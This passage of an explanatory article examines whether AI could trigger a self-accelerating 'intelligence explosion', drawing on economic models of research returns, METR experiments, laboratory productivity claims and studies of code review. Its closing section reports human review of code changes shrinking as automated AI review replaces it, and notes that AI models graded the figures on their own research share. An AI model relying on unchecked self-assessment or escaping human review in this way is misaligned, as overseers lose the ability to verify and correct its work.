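| 10th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 57 months |
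| First ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

Research gets harder in all three columns. Progress still speeds up when r is 1.2, but making the software about a thousand times as efficient takes more than six years. If the times in that column kept shrinking forever, they would add up to about nine years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so some assumption has to fail before then. For example, r may fall as the software approaches its maximum possible efficiency.

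*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this kind of runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that those models neglect the time each round of improvement takes. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months to build, and successive generations multiply capability, on some chosen measure, by two, four and eight. After nine months the AI is 64 times as capable and its growth is still accelerating, but there is no date on which its capability becomes infinite.

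Moore's law had an r of about 5, since chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled only about four times. A field's research productivity can therefore fall steeply while its returns stay far above the threshold. Chip progress didn't lead to runaway growth because denser chips could not take over their designers' work.

### Estimates for software

Published estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher values for some other kinds of software. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organisation Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. Progress would slow sharply if r were 0.4 and accelerate within a few doublings if it were 3.6.

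In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how to calculate r from growth rates. If progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both on a logarithmic scale. They assume that the efficiency of AI software and the effort spent on improving it have each tripled every year, so r is 1.

Both inputs are rough. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, and r varies greatly depending on which is used. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency in the main phase of training grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. If research effort still triples each year, r is about 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Anson Ho estimated that the whole process of building a model becomes ten times as efficient each year, which makes r about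 2.1.

Research effort is no easier to measure. Outsiders know roughly how many people the leading laboratories employ, but not how many of them do research. They also have almost no data on what the laboratories spend running AI for their own research. With evidence this poor, nobody can confidently say whether r is above or below 1.

### Whether experiments need more computers

The table is based on the assumption that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they would share the same computers for their experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other runs that didn't directly produce a public model.

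How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments. Suppose a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power, and that the two inputs counted equally at the start. If researchers could fully replace experiments, research would go about 50 times as fast. If the speed of research is the square root of the product of the two inputs, a common assumption in economics, it would go 10 times as fast. If the inputs are poor substitutes and the speed follows their harmonic mean, even a million times as many researchers could not double it.

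Under the square-root assumption, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only about 41%. Progress on fixed hardware would then accelerate only if r were above 2.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to find out which assumption is closest to the truth. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a direct test in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper but less reliable method would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computers or both.

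Training may also run short of computing power. Gundlach's results suggest that many new algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version of this with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until T rises too. An AI that automated the search for algorithms could then make many discoveries that its computers were too small to use.

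They also give a reason why the past may be a poor guide here. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they expected to have more computing power every year. A system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at its own scale, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

The amount of hardware can also grow, because a better AI model can bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a larger version of their model, where it can make progress accelerate even if better software alone would not. It is probably slower than the software loop because chips and power supplies take time to build.

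### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers from outside. They multiply r by the effect of better software on AI ability and by the effect of AI ability on research effort. Progress accelerates if the product is greater than 1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures ability by combining scores on many benchmarks. Judging from past models, a gain of roughly 15% in software efficiency raises a model's score by one point. If r is 1, research effort must also grow by 15% to keep efficiency growing at the same pace. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a one-point gain in ability adds at least 15% to the total research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more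 productive.

They estimate the real figure at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster at all. By 2026, engineers at Anthropic were reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

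Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it is right, it describes how much AI helps people with their tasks, and people's work is only one input to research. But the effect of a one-point gain is probably increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the choice of r. With Ho's estimate of software progress, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, which is below 9%. In a research note (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

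An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI becoming much better at making training more efficient but not at most other work. AI could even improve only some of the algorithms that go into a model, in which case progress would speed up only until the remaining algorithms took up most of the computing power. A routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and AlphaEvolve's faster matrix routine saved only 1% of Gemini's training time.

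METR's experiments with a small language model called NanoGPT show what such a spurt can look like. Volunteers compete to train the model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times as fast. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. Much of that time went into ideas that failed.

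METR then gave six AI models the same task, starting from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each to spend. The agents found some gains cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that returns to further spending fell much faster than they do for people and levelled off in the low thousands of dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and gains nothing from working longer once they are gone. A more capable agent may reach higher, so we can't infer the next generation's limit from the current one's.

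### What the laboratories report about themselves

Much of the newest evidence comes from the companies that build the systems, and outsiders can check little of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a shift from staff writing code by hand to agents writing and editing whole files. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that its developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. The company called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

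The fourfold estimate comes from a survey of 130 Anthropic employees in March 2026, and the company thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of the company's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk. It cited problems with the number of people surveyed and the wording, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

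Another METR note (2026) estimated how much the eightfold rise in code increased research. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and eight times as much code is eight times as valuable, a standard formula gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times as much research. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. If AI writes longer programs to do the same job, the true figure is lower still.

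Gains measured outside the laboratories have been smaller. In METR's survey of technical workers (2026), the median participant reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. According to METR's update on its trials with programmers (2026), experienced developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Later trials suggested that some of the same developers had become 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR believes the true gain could be much larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most had often dropped out of the experiment.

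Laboratories also publish estimates of how much of their research AI does. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, cites Anthropic's figure that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only broad supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic acknowledged in September that its own models had made the ratings behind this figure. A rise in this share shows that people are delegating more, but not how much faster the research is going, because the delegated work may be the easiest quarter and people may still slow down the rest.

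Spending has a similar weakness as evidence. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The company evidently thinks the help is worth paying for, but the chart measures an input to research and doesn't show how much the research produced.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam uses some of these reports to argue that a runaway loop is not close. He cites OpenAI's record of real research tasks, in which its models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes, and the July result was much the same as that for the year so far. Benchmarks had suggested that length would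 be around four hours for a leading model of that period. Naam adds that Anthropic's own chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks, but completing none entirely on its own.

The contrast with benchmarks is good evidence that research is messier than programming tests. The lack of improvement over seven months is harder to interpret, since researchers may give models harder tasks as the models improve. Naam also estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The figures of 9% and 15% from Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much smaller gap, so people who agree that the loop is too weak still disagree widely about how weak it is.

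METR has since used Anthropic's private data to report on progress inside the company. In the report, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes how several forecasters then predicted earlier dates for very powerful AI, though he asks whether a few points on Anthropic's internal graph should change their forecasts so much.

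If METR's guess is right, AI is already speeding up AI research at one company. This acceleration would be self-sustaining only if each gain made the next come sooner without extra staff or computers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it now costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

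### More code than people can review

AI-written code also has to pass through the rest of an organisation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to approve. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

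Output per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, a factor of 2.09. Part of that increase came from other causes that affected the whole company. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with coworkers in the same month, and attribute a factor of about 1.46 to AI. The pull requests also got larger, so developers had not simply split their work into more pieces. The exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

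The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled and reviewers could not keep up.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but weaker evidence about hidden defects or hard-to-maintain code. Spending on one of the AI tools rose about twentyfold in nine months, while output per developer rose 1.7 times. This looks like diminishing returns, although developers may also have been using the tool for harder work. The gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022, where He and colleagues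 found no clear effect.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found signs of a similar change in open-source AI projects. By the end of the study period, at least 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI work. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI work, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with it. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally. However, the review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

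AI has less effect on the later stages of software production. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that it increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

These studies measure people using AI to build ordinary software, so they cannot give the value of r for a system that improves itself. Such a system could use a faster training routine as soon as it worked, without waiting for customers to download anything. Human review would not have to slow the system down either, if its operators let AI review all the changes. The company in He and colleagues' study replaced only part of its human review this way. With no human review, the system's progress would depend more on how often the automated reviewer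 was wrong. The studies do show that writing code was only part of the work, and that making it several times faster moved the delay to whatever still needed human judgement. In AI research, that includes deciding which experiments should get the limited computing power.
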